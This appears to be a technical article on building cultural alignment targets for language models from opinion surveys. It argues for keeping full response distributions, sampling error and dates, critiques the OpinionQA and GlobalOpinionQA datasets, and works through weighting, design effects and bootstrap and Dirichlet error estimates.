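# Cultural alignment targets that carry a full response distribution, its uncertainty and its trend

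## What a country average leaves out

A cultural alignment target is a record of a population's views, usually from a national opinion survey. Researchers compare a language model's answers with this record, and developers can tune a model towards it. If 46% of a country's adults agree with a statement, that figure belongs in the target, and researchers can judge a model against it when the model describes opinion in the country or answers as its people would.

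In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) define cultural value alignment as agreement with the distribution of judgments within a community. Many targets contain only one average per country, at one date. Yao and colleagues object that a single aggregated profile can present a narrow set of perspectives as everyone's view.

### The surveys

Most of the data comes from the World Values Survey, which researchers have run in waves in over 120 countries since 1981. Interviewers visit a representative sample of adults at home and take them through a long questionnaire. Its sister project, the European Values Study, shares a core set of questions. According to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*, the latest joint file holds the answers of more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, collected between 2017 and 2022. An eighth wave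 began in January 2024. The University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies lists it as planned for 2024–2026, but Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish research foundation, now expects it to finish by the end of 2028. Because this wave is unfinished, studies from 2026 still compare models with answers that people gave several years earlier.

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, works more quickly. For *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026), it interviewed people in about three dozen countries from 8 February to 13 May 2026. It has conducted more than 800,000 interviews in over 110 countries for its Global Attitudes surveys and related projects. According to its *International Surveys*, the samples are random, usually include at least 1,000 people per country, and are weighted to match official statistics on gender, age and education.

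### From a population to a point on a map

The simplest way to summarize survey answers is to number the options and take the mean. The Inglehart-Welzel cultural map reduces ten questions to two coordinates. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) defines the vertical axis, which runs from traditional to secular-rational values, as a measure of how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how free people are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives.

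The questions behind the axes are more down-to-earth than the names. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists five items under the traditional axis: the importance of God, the justifiability of abortion, a preference for obedience and faith over independence in children, national pride, and respect for authority. The survival axis also has five: unhappiness, distrust of other people, unwillingness to sign a petition, disapproval of homosexuality, and a priority on security.

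To place a country on the map, analysts take the weighted mean answer to each question, standardise it by subtracting a fixed average μ and dividing by a fixed standard deviation σ, and combine the ten results into two numbers, one for each axis. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) uses a plain average of the questions on each axis; other studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums along which countries differ most. All these steps are linear, so a country's position depends only on its mean answers. Standardising each respondent's answer x before averaging would give the same result, (x̄ − μ)/σ, where x̄ is the mean answer. The spread of answers is lost when the mean is taken, and no later step can restore it. The models in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* gave a full distribution for each question, which the study converted to a mean to place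 it on the map.

*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) placed five GPT models on the map and found all of them near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When prompted to answer for a particular country, GPT-4o was still 1.57 map units from that country's point on average. The study also found that such prompting gave no improvement or made the match worse for 19–29% of countries. All of these results compare averages. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) found that a model's alignment score can rise while its answers converge on the majority's.

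### One question, two dates

The figures in this table are invented. The first two rows show how a representative sample of one country's adults responded to the same statement in 2012 and 2018. The last two rows describe two other imaginary countries.

| Invented data | Agree strongly (1) | Agree (2) | Disagree (3) | Disagree strongly (4) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15% | 25% | 35% | 25% | 2.70 |
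| 2018 | 20% | 26% | 29% | 25% | 2.59 |
| Lukewarm country | 0% | 41% | 59% | 0% | 2.59 |
| Two camps | 47% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 2.59 |

An analyst who had only the means would see a drift of about a tenth of a step, towards the scale's midpoint of 2.5, and would probably describe a country edging towards the middle. The shares tell against that. Agreement of both kinds rose from 40 to 46%. Strong disagreement did not move. Mild disagreement lost six points, and five of those six turn up under "agree strongly", so the two ends of the scale together grew from 40 to 45% of the population. (These are net changes. Each wave reaches different people, so nobody can tell from the table who changed their mind.)

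A country where most people are lukewarm and a country split into two opposing camps can both have a mean of 2.59, so the mean alone doesn't distinguish them. A model tuned only to that mean could imitate either.

Inglehart and Welzel argued in 2010 that differences between countries are much larger than differences within them, which would justify plotting each country's average. Fischer and Schwartz disagree. In *Whence differences in value priorities?* (2011), they analysed three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. They took this to refute strong claims that culture determines values.

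*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten commercial models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. A respondent's country explained about as much of the variation in how well the models matched that person as fifteen social characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Country and these characteristics together explained substantially more than either alone. So country matters, but so do the divisions that a country mean averages away. Someone building a target does not have to settle which matters more, because the survey file already contains the share of respondents who gave each answer, and keeping those shares takes almost no extra work.

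### How firm the point is

A pair of map coordinates also looks more exact than it is. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the map exercise with twelve models and 88 countries. They put the ten questions to each model under thirty system prompts: ten ways of telling it that it was an ordinary person, each in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. They also ran one of the prompts with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's chance choices of words. For each model and question they then computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

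NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The numerator contains two terms, the standard deviations of the model's answers across seeds and across prompts. The denominator is the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs.

The "signal" in that figure is the spread between models, so a high ratio means that noise is large relative to the differences among models. It is weak evidence about whether the same holds for differences among countries. When the models agree on a question, even slight noise produces a high ratio. Nine of the twelve models are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but GPT-4o also exceeded the threshold on six of its ten questions.

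The result on tone does not depend on the ratio, and it is a bigger problem for anyone who ranks models by their distance from a country. Changing the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 map units, which Nguyen and Ahmad liken to the distance between actual countries, but it hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B. Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused some questions. Llama3.1-8B refused to rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the thirty prompts, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic, refused the question on national pride. The models' broad location did hold up, since every model that Nguyen and Ahmad could place landed in the self-expression half of the map, as in the earlier GPT study.

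They call the map a lossy projection because two models with the same coordinates can differ on individual questions. They want a confidence region around every model's position. The country's position needs one too, because it is estimated from a sample.

### Three things that "uncertain" can mean

If a model tells a reader that opinion on the invented question is "uncertain", the reader could take this to mean that opinion is *contested* (people disagree with one another), *imprecisely measured* by the survey, or *changing* over time. Any of these can be true without the other two, as a few more invented cases show.

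- **Contested only.** A survey of 50,000 people finds a 50–50 split in 2012 and the same split in 2018. The shares are known to within half a point and have not moved.
- **Imprecisely measured only.** In a country where about 92% have agreed for decades, a pollster interviews 80 people at random. Hardly anyone dissents and nothing is changing, but the margin of error is about six points either way.
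- **Changing only.** With 20,000 interviews in each wave, agreement climbs from 92 to 97%. The margin is under half a point, and at neither date is there much of an opposition.

The running example is contested in both years. It is harder to tell whether opinion moved, because sampling error (the gap between a survey's result and the true figure caused by asking only some people) could account for part of the six-point rise. How large a part depends on how many people answered the survey.

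A country average hides how responses are distributed. A mean near the midpoint can come from two hostile camps or from general indifference, and a confidence interval around it measures only how precisely the mean is estimated. A narrow interval around 2.59 would therefore show that the mean is well known, even if the population were deeply divided. The noise that Nguyen and Ahmad measured comes from the model, so it should not be included in a statement about how divided or how well measured a population is.

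### What a fuller target records

A target that keeps these things apart needs seven fields.

| Field | What it holds | In the invented example, for 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | Exact text and options, and anything said just before | The statement, with four options |
| Population | The people the sample stands for | The country's adults |
| Fieldwork date | When the interviews took place | 2018 |
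| Shares | Weighted percentage choosing each option | 20, 26, 29, 25 |
| Error | Number of interviews and the sampling error | Still missing: the shares do not supply it |
| Change | Difference from earlier waves, with their dates | +5, +1, −6 and 0 points since 2012 |
| Comparability notes | Anything besides opinion that differs between surveys | Same statement and options in both years |

Pollsters already expect much of this from each other. *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), calls for the exact wording of every question and the context that came before it. AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* also require the dates, the number of completed interviews and, for random samples, the sampling error. The sampling error must come with a note on whether it allows for the design effect, the change in precision caused by clustering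 and weighting.

Question wording also affects the model's results. The median noise ratio for one item was 1.45 when Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God", and it fell to 0.95 when they restored the survey's own question on how important God is. The target itself is limited in what it covers. Yao and colleagues found that abstract questionnaires only weakly capture the priorities people apply in concrete situations.

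A country average often describes only part of the country's population. The European Social Survey includes people aged 15 and over, while Pew surveys adults aged 18 and over. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compare models with Kenyans interviewed in English rather than all Kenyans. Survey dates can also be imprecise. The World Values Survey's label "wave 7, 2017–2022" covers six years, and the wave's final release includes data for India from 2023.

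Builders will be most tempted to skip the comparability notes. Historically, Pew did about two-thirds of its international polls face to face, but during the COVID-19 pandemic it worked only by telephone, according to Pew Research Center's *Survey Mode and Sample Design*. People may answer differently by phone than in person, and without a note that difference would look like a change of opinion. Comparisons between countries can also be unreliable. Wightman and colleagues cite a warning by Alemán and Woods that, outside the advanced post-industrial democracies, the World Values Survey's value scales may not measure the same thing from one country to the next.

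### Reporting a population and answering as one

A model can use such a target in two ways. For someone reading about a country, it can *report* that in 2018, 46% agreed and 54% disagreed, with a quarter of all adults disagreeing strongly. For a researcher simulating a survey, it can *answer as the population would*, with each run standing in for one respondent, so that over many runs it picks "agree strongly" a fifth of the time and "disagree strongly" a quarter of the time. Whether a population's views should guide the model's own views is a separate question. An average of 2.59 is a poor basis for either use, since no respondent can choose that answer.

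Wedgwood and colleagues tested how much the framing matters, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey, four models and thirteen country-language pairs. In one prompt they told the model that the user came from the country, in another they told it to answer as if it came from there itself, and in a third they asked how someone from there would answer. They scored each prompt by how much closer it brought the model's answer to the human distribution, compared with the answer the model gave in English with no country named.

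| Model | User is from the country | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction beat role-play for three of the four models, and in all thirteen pairings for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The framing made almost no difference for Claude. The gains from prediction were largest on religion and smallest, sometimes negative, on trust in institutions and on democracy.

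Every prompt in the experiment asked for a single option, though, so none fully tested either reporting a population's answers or answering as that population. On the invented 2018 question, the best single choice is "disagree", which is still 0.91 of a step from the average respondent, however much the model knows about the country. A model has to state four shares and a date to report that population properly, and it has to reproduce those shares over hundreds of separate replies to answer as the population.

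## What OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA measured, and what they dropped

Two benchmarks from 2023, both still in use, already compare models with the distribution of survey answers instead of the average. OpinionQA covers groups within the United States, and GlobalOpinionQA covers countries. Both put multiple-choice questions from existing polls to a model and measure how far its distribution over the options is from the respondents'. They differ mainly in how much of the original survey they kept besides the questions.

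### OpinionQA and the American public

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 questions from 15 polls in Pew's American Trends Panel. The questions cover subjects such as privacy, guns and health, and a typical poll had thousands of respondents. The data include each person's answers and demographic details, so the researchers could compute the distribution of answers for the whole public and for each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, Mormons and people aged 65 or over.

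For a question q, the distribution is a weighted sum over the respondents h:

D(q) = Σ w_h F(h, q)

Here F(h, q) is the option person h chose, w_h is that person's weight, and the weights add up to 1. If a survey has no weights, everyone counts equally.

For the model's distribution, the researchers used the probability it assigned to each option's letter. They excluded refusals from the distributions and compared refusal rates separately, so frequent refusals alone don't lower a model's agreement.

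"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?", which introduced OpinionQA, tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. It scored the match between their answers and people's from 0 to 1, using a measure that accounts for the order of the answer options. The same measure can compare two groups of people. On most topics, the models' answers matched the US public's about as closely as Democrats' answers match Republicans' on climate change.

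Tuning on human feedback seemed to widen the gap. OpenAI's untuned davinci scored 0.772 against very conservative Americans and 0.774 against liberals. The tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721, so agreement fell with both groups, but about twice as much with the very conservative. The tuned model also tended to put most of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group helped only modestly. The liberal lean was not uniform, since even text-davinci-003 gave conservative answers on religion.

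All nine models are obsolete, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the data are still useful. OpinionQA keeps individual answers, so later researchers can count them. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025), for example, used 385 of the questions, each with at least 400 responses from people with complete profiles. The poll labels can also be traced to dated Pew surveys. Researchers can therefore still calculate a margin of error for an OpinionQA question. A trend is harder to get because Santurkar and colleagues chose the 15 polls to cover a range of topics rather than to follow one question over time.

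### GlobalOpinionQA and its three prompts

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to other countries. They collected 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from wave 7 of the World Values Survey. They tested only one model, which their employer, Anthropic, had tuned with human feedback and Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model on a written list of principles.

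The GlobalOpinionQA study used three kinds of prompt. The default prompt gave the survey question as written. The second asked how someone from a named country would answer, for six countries. For the third, the model translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish and then answered them in that language.

By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Naming a country made the answers most similar to that country's, but changing the language did not have the same effect. When the researchers asked in Russian, the answers still resembled American, Canadian and some European opinion more than Russian opinion. Poor translation probably doesn't explain this, since native speakers gave the translations average ratings of 4.62 to 4.88 out of 5.

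The two methods could produce opposite answers about the same country. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model said the government should be able to prevent calls for violent protest, as did 57% of Turkish respondents. When asked the question in Turkish, it chose free speech.

### Democracy, the economy and unmarried sex

One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. Under the default prompt, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Among survey respondents, 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. No single distribution could match all three countries, but the model was far off even for the United States, one of the countries it matched best overall. Durmus and colleagues note that models tuned on human feedback tend to spread their probability less evenly than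 untuned ones.

The other question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Here the researchers also tried naming a country.

| Answer | Model, default | Model, Russia named | Russian respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally unacceptable | 0.8% | 73.9% | about 31% |
| Morally acceptable | not reported | 0.5% | 42.1% |

By default, the model's share for "unacceptable" was about 30 points lower than the share of Russian respondents who chose it, and 67.3% went to "depends on the situation". When the researchers named Russia, the model's share for "unacceptable" was about 43 points too high, and almost nothing went to "depends on the situation", which Russians chose more often than "unacceptable". The model's stated justification was traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. But about 31% of Americans also chose "unacceptable", so the survey shows no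 gap between the two countries on that option that a stereotype could explain.

This limits what the main result on naming countries shows. "Most similar to Russia" is only a ranking. The model's answers were closer to Russia's than to any other country's, but they could still have been far from Russia's.

### Four columns

Durmus and colleagues concede that averaging responses within a country hides how much its people differ. This slightly overstates the problem, because the share of respondents choosing each answer still shows how divided they are. The country data don't show which groups disagree, because they aren't broken down by age, religion or anything else, but other losses are more serious.

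Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023) lists the four columns of the released file:

- **question**: the text of the survey question
- **selections**: for each country, the percentage choosing each option
- **options**: the list of answers
- **source**: GAS for Pew's Global Attitudes surveys, or WVS

There is no column for the number of people interviewed and none for the date of the fieldwork. The paper defines a country's share for option o as

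P(o) = n_o / n

where n_o is the number of respondents who chose the option and n is the number who answered the question. The file contains only the result of the division. (The formula also has no weights, though Pew weights the percentages it publishes.)

Respondent counts can't be reliably recovered from the decimals in the GlobalOpinionQA file, *llm_global_opinions*. In one row, Russians say when they expect China to replace the United States as the leading superpower. Their shares are 0.1176, 0.2, 0.1529 and 0.5294, which are 10, 17, 13 and 45 divided by 85. These numbers fit whole percentages that added up to 85, with the other 15% giving no answer, and were then rescaled to total 100%, so 85 is almost certainly not the number of respondents. An analyst who took it for the sample size would calculate a margin of error of about 11 points, when a sample of 1,000 would give about 3.

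A few rows have worse problems. In one, the question is whether overwhelming military force is the best way to defeat terrorism, but the nine answer options come from four different questions. Australia has 0% for both terrorism answers, 18% and 30% for two statements about coronavirus, 21% and 30% for two about foreign policy, and 1% for "don't know". The Chinese figures concern terrorism and the American ones concern whether countries can solve problems by working together, so any distance computed on that row is meaningless. The conversion seems to have matched questions by their shared opening words and then averaged the results.

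### Two decades in one file

The rows have no dates, but their subjects range from the Iraq war to coronavirus. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) went back to the original surveys and used Pew data from 2002 to 2022 and wave 7 of the World Values Survey, so the pool spans about twenty years.

That matters more for subjects on which opinion can move within months, and most of the questions fall under two of these, "politics and policy" and "regions and countries". One question, written in the present tense, is whether the United States should keep its troops in Iraq until the situation has stabilised. A model given this question in 2026 has to guess which year to answer for, because the evaluator cannot specify it.

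The only hints about time are in some of the country labels. India appears as "Current national sample", "Old national sample" and "Non-national sample", and the dataset card defines none of them. Pew Research Center's *India and Pakistan* says its results come from national samples "unless otherwise noted". Pew Research Center (2026) omits some years from its trends because the sample design or population coverage differed, often because the older sample was less representative. A "non-national" sample therefore probably missed part of the country, and "old" and "current" probably refer to two designs for the Indian sample. "Current" can mean 2023 at the latest, because Anthropic's *llm_global_opinions* (2023) went online that June.

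It is tempting to treat "old" and "current" as a trend. This is what happens for a question on whether air pollution is a problem in India:

| Sample | Very big | Moderately big | Small | Not a problem | Don't know or refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, as released | 50% | 27% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| Current, as released | 44% | 24% | 14% | 5% | 13% |
| Current, without the last column | 51% | 28% | 16% | 6% | – |

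With "don't know" answers excluded from both of the first two rows, the share of Indians who call air pollution a very big problem rises by one point. The rows as given show a six-point fall because the old figures apparently exclude those answers and the current ones include them. The old figures look rescaled, like the Russian ones, this time with a total of 96. The real change may be in the share of people with no answer, which went from about 4% to 13%. Pew has had the same problem, and put some of its 2023 Indian results in a separate table because non-response differed too much from the 2026 survey.

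### What someone would have to recover

Assuming 1,000 interviews everywhere would give a rough margin of error. *Predicting Survey Response with Quotation-based Modeling* (2023) used Pew's original data on one question, favourability towards the United States, covering 172 combinations of country and year. These had an average of 1,007 participants, with a spread of 379 either side. Near an even split, the margin of error is almost 4 points at the low end of that range (628 interviews) and about 2.6 at the high end (1,386), before any allowance for clustering and weighting.

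Measuring a trend requires at least two dated distributions for the same question, from comparable samples. Each row of GlobalOpinionQA has one list of response shares per country label. If Pew asked a question in five years, a user cannot tell whether the list comes from one of those years or is an average of several. The original surveys do record the year, as those 172 country-year combinations show.

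Set against the seven fields of a fuller target, the two benchmarks look like this:

| Field | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA's released file |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | Yes | Yes, but some rows merge several questions |
| Population | US public and 60 groups | A country name, sometimes with a sample label |
| Fieldwork date | Traceable through the poll label | No |
| Shares | Computable, with weights | Yes, with inconsistent handling of "don't know" |
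| Error | Computable from individual answers and weights | No |
| Change | Only where an earlier or later poll repeats the question | No |
| Comparability notes | In Pew's documentation | No, apart from the undefined labels |

To fill the gaps in the right-hand column, a builder has to match each row to the survey or surveys it came from. Those surveys can supply the fieldwork dates, the number of respondents, the weights, the original "don't know" share, and any change in wording, coverage or interview method. The matches won't always be exact. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) warns that a new rounding procedure in 2024 can make older published results differ slightly from current ones. Some gaps may remain, since Wu and colleagues found no public individual-level data for 17 of the countries in their study.

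### Still in use in 2026

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (November 2026) draws 500 items each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and adds 250 questions from polls whose fieldwork began between 1 October and 6 November 2026. The GPT and Claude models in the study are unlikely to have trained on the results of those polls, because their reported training cutoffs were June 2026 or earlier. But any recent model could have trained on GlobalOpinionQA, which has been online since 2023.

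*Demographic Pluralism*, from September 2026, relies more heavily on GlobalOpinionQA. Wu and colleagues at Amazon wanted to predict a country's response distribution without using any survey answers. They used a processed version of the dataset with 2,088 questions and 28,763 country-question cases. In 56.8% of these cases, no option had more than 60% of the answers, so most cases lacked a clear consensus.

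Their method splits a country into groups by age and gender, and also by education, religion or ethnicity when a model labels them relevant to the question. Each group's weight is the product of its traits' population shares, which assumes the traits are independent. A model discards implausible combinations of traits and writes one to three opinions that people in each remaining group might hold. A model then answers the survey question once from each viewpoint, and the researchers average the resulting distributions.

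This cut the Jensen-Shannon distance from the survey distribution by 12.8–24.5% across four open models of up to about 15 billion parameters, compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that combines models trained on the writing of different communities. The distance is zero when two distributions are identical. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 0.355 to 0.268. Allowing only one opinion per group raised it to 0.385, while dropping the demographic groups altogether raised it to 0.306, so disagreement within groups seems to have mattered more than the groups themselves.

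For example, Pakistanis were asked whether protecting the environment should come first even at some cost to growth and jobs, with four options from "completely agree" to "completely disagree". The survey shares were 30, 30, 23 and 16%. A model given only the country predicted 26, 52, 12 and 10%, and the new method predicted 28, 32, 23 and 17%. The new method's match is impressive, but the file doesn't give the year or sample size of the survey distribution.

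Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiment three times and report standard deviations of at most 0.002. Those figures measure how much the models' output varied between runs, not sampling error in the surveys. Oddly, counting every group equally gave a slightly better prediction than weighting groups by their share of the population (0.268 against 0.275 for Qwen2.5-7B), and in poorer countries the predictions for larger groups tended to be further from the national distribution. Wu and colleagues list noise in the survey distributions as one of three possible reasons for these errors, but they test none of the three. Testing for survey noise would require the sample sizes, which GlobalOpinionQA left out.

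## Building the distribution and stating its error

A survey's original data file has one row per respondent, with that person's answers and usually a weight. To build a target, a builder chooses the population and the question, applies the weights, decides how to treat people who gave no opinion, computes the shares and attaches the error. The choices made before computing the shares can move a share by more than the margin of error, so the target should record them.

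### The population and the question

In wave 7, the World Values Survey team in Russia included migrants and temporary residents but left out prisons, military settlements and hospitals, so "adults in Russia" does not fully describe the population it surveyed. A target labelled "Russians" would appear to cover people who had no chance of being interviewed.

The answer scale matters as much as the wording. The European Social Survey's 2023–2024 round had three climate questions, each in three versions, and each respondent got one version at random. One scale ran from 0 to 10, another from 1 to 5 and the third from 0 to 4. The 1-to-5 scale started at "very likely", while the others started at "not at all likely". A builder has to treat the answers to each version as a separate distribution, based on only part of the sample.

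Yao and colleagues found that people's answers to abstract questionnaires predicted which of two values they would put first in a specific situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a builder who wants a target about duties to elderly parents needs a question about those duties.

### Weights

Suppose university graduates make up half of the 1,200 respondents in the invented 2018 survey but only 30% of the country's adults. If 60% of graduates and 40% of everyone else agree with the statement, a simple count gives 50% agreement.

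To correct this, the survey organisation gives each graduate a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and everyone else a weight of 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The weighted share who agree is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%, the figure in the running example. Without weights, the target would show a 50% split, even though the country leans towards disagreement.

Surveys usually weight responses by several traits at once. One national team in the World Values Survey, led by Alejandro Moreno, weighted by sex, age and education because its sample differed from the population by up to 4.9 points in some education categories.

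A builder who combines countries must also choose how to weight them. The European Social Survey supplies weights that correct each country's sample and others that also scale countries by population. With the second kind, a German respondent counts for more than an Icelandic one in a pooled "European" distribution. Wightman and colleagues used only the first kind, so that large countries would not dominate.

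### "Don't know" and refusals

In the European Social Survey, 14.9% of respondents did not place themselves on the left–right scale, and 13.2% did not say how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. For each of the other value questions that Wightman and colleagues used, fewer than 10% gave no answer. For each of the two questions people skipped most, at least one of their ten models also refused to answer in all 20 attempts, so people and models seem to avoid some of the same subjects.

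The usual practice is to drop people without an opinion and rescale the rest to 100%, which is equivalent to assuming that they would have split like everyone else. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) tested that assumption on US state polls from four presidential elections and found that both it and dividing undecided voters evenly were inadequate.

In the running example, suppose that 100 people said "don't know" besides the 1,200 who chose one of the four options. Ignoring weights, 552 of the 1,300 agreed, or 42.5%. If all 100 were inclined to agree, the figure would be 50.2%. The rescaled 46% is one guess within that range.

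It is safer to keep "don't know" as its own share, and refusals as another if the file separates them. A person who doesn't know may have no view, while a person who refuses may have one and prefer not to share it. The builder can still publish rescaled shares next to the full ones, as long as anyone comparing a model with them treats the model's non-answers the same way.

### From 1,200 respondents to 800

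To find the error of a share, give each respondent a 1 for agreement and a 0 for anything else. If a share p of the population agrees, the variance of one random person's score is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent people divides this variance by n, so the standard error of the share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a share of p = 0.46 and a sample of n = 1,200, the standard error is 1.44 percentage points. About 95% of random samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the margin of error is 2.8 points.

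The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so each extra interview reduces it by less. The World Values Survey raised its required sample from 1,000 to 1,200, which cuts the margin by about 0.3 percentage points for answers near an even split. Its New Zealand team, which surveyed by post, complained that the change barely reduced the margin but greatly increased postage and printing costs.

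This formula assumes that everyone counts equally and that no respondent's answer helps to predict another's. Unequal weights break the first assumption. They multiply the variance by roughly

n Σw² / (Σw)²

which is 1.16 for the weights of 0.6 and 1.4 above.

Clustering breaks the second assumption. To save on travel, the World Values Survey team in Myanmar planned 12 interviews in each of 30 urban wards and 70 villages. Neighbours tend to think alike, so the twelfth interview in a village adds less information than the first. If interviewers see m people in each place and answers within a place have a correlation of ρ, clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 12 interviews per place, a correlation of only 0.027 multiplies the variance by 1.30.

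The design effect is the ratio of the survey's actual variance to that of a simple random sample of the same size. If the running example has Myanmar's layout, its design effect is about 1.16 × 1.30 = 1.5. Dividing the number of respondents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, 1,200/1.5 = 800. The standard error of the 46% is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 800), or 1.76 points, and the margin of error is 3.5 points. The population's agreement probably lies between 42.5% and 49.5%.

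The World Values Survey requires an effective sample of at least 1,500 in large countries such as China and Russia. Russia's team aimed for 1,800 interviews, which is enough only if the design effect is no higher than 1.2.

### A group of 80

Suppose that 80 of the 1,200 respondents belong to a religious minority, and that their answers split the same way as the country's. With the same design effect, their effective sample size is 53.

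| Invented data, 2018 | Share | Margin for the country | Margin for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 20% | ±2.8 | ±10.7 |
| Agree | 26% | ±3.0 | ±11.8 |
| Disagree | 29% | ±3.1 | ±12.2 |
| Disagree strongly | 25% | ±3.0 | ±11.6 |
| Agree, both kinds | 46% | ±3.5 | ±13.4 |

Agreement in the group could be anywhere from about 33 to 59%, so the survey can't show which side has the majority, or even which of the four answers is the most popular. (If the 80 live scattered over the whole country, clustering hardly affects them and the last margin falls to about 12 points. That doesn't rescue the estimate.)

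The number of respondents needed to make a group's distribution usable depends on the differences the target has to show. To estimate the group's rate of agreement to within 5 percentage points, the survey would need about 570 interviews with its members. A builder who can't get that many could merge the group with a similar one, or report only the shares that agree and disagree.

The national result can also be used as the estimate for a group. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* tested this on weekly US polls from October and November 2026. Across twenty demographic and political groups, the national result was on average as accurate as asking 15 random members of the group. For men and women, whose views are close to the average, it was as accurate as asking 179. The estimate worth 53 effective respondents is therefore probably more accurate than the national result for a minority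 with distinctive views, but less accurate for a group like women.

### Carrying the error of all four shares

A margin for each share is not quite enough, because the errors are correlated. The shares must add up to 100%, so a sample with too many people in one option has too few in the others. Nobody can choose two options at once, and from this it follows that the covariance between the errors of shares i and j is

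−p_i p_j / n_eff

where n_eff is the effective sample size. For "agree strongly" and "agree", the correlation is about −0.3. Someone who added their errors as if they were independent would give total agreement a margin of 4.1 points instead of 3.5. For the gap between two options, the mistake goes the other way. "Disagree strongly" leads "agree strongly" by 5 points, and the margin on that lead is 4.6 points, compared with 4.1 if the errors were independent.

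To handle this without a new formula for every comparison, a builder can store a few thousand plausible versions of the whole distribution. The bootstrap produces them by resampling respondents:

1. Draw 1,200 respondents from the file with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. In a clustered survey, draw 100 whole wards and villages instead and keep everyone interviewed there.
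2. Recalculate the weights for the new sample and compute its four shares.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and save each set of shares.
4. For any quantity, such as total agreement or the lead of one option, compute it in every set and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Wightman and colleagues used 5,000 resamples and drew respondents individually, so their intervals leave out any effect of clustering. The sample was so large that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6's average agreement with people was only 0.7024 to 0.7034. When they also resampled the model's repeated answers, the interval widened to 0.6957 to 0.7104. Sampling error matters far more for a single question in a single country.

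The other method uses a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to 100%:

1. Multiply each share by the effective sample size. For the running example this gives 160, 208, 232 and 200.
2. Add a small number to each, for instance 1, to represent what the builder assumed before seeing the survey. The result is 161, 209, 233 and 201.
3. Draw a few thousand sets of shares from the Dirichlet distribution with these four parameters. Most statistical software has a function for this.
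4. Compute ranges from the sets in the same way as for the bootstrap.

Total agreement is between 42.6 and 49.5%, almost the same as before. The easiest mistake is to use 1,200 instead of 800 in the first step, which makes every interval too narrow.

The bootstrap is better when the builder has the respondent file, since it can reflect the real clusters and weights. The Dirichlet method needs only the published shares and an effective sample size, but it applies one design effect to every option. Its estimates are more believable, though, when nobody in the sample chose an option. If none of the 80 people in the minority had chosen "disagree strongly", every bootstrap sample would put that share at zero, while the Dirichlet method would give a 95% chance that it is below about 5%.

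The numbers added in the second step can also reflect the national result. Adding the equivalent of 15 respondents who answer like the country as a whole pulls a small group's shares towards the national ones. If 35% of the minority agreed strongly, compared with 20% nationally, the combined estimate would be (53 × 35 + 15 × 20)/68, or about 32%. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* uses the same weighted average to combine a language model's predictions with real answers. That may help a pollster, but a target for testing language models would be circular if it included their predictions.

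### Errors that a larger sample does not reduce

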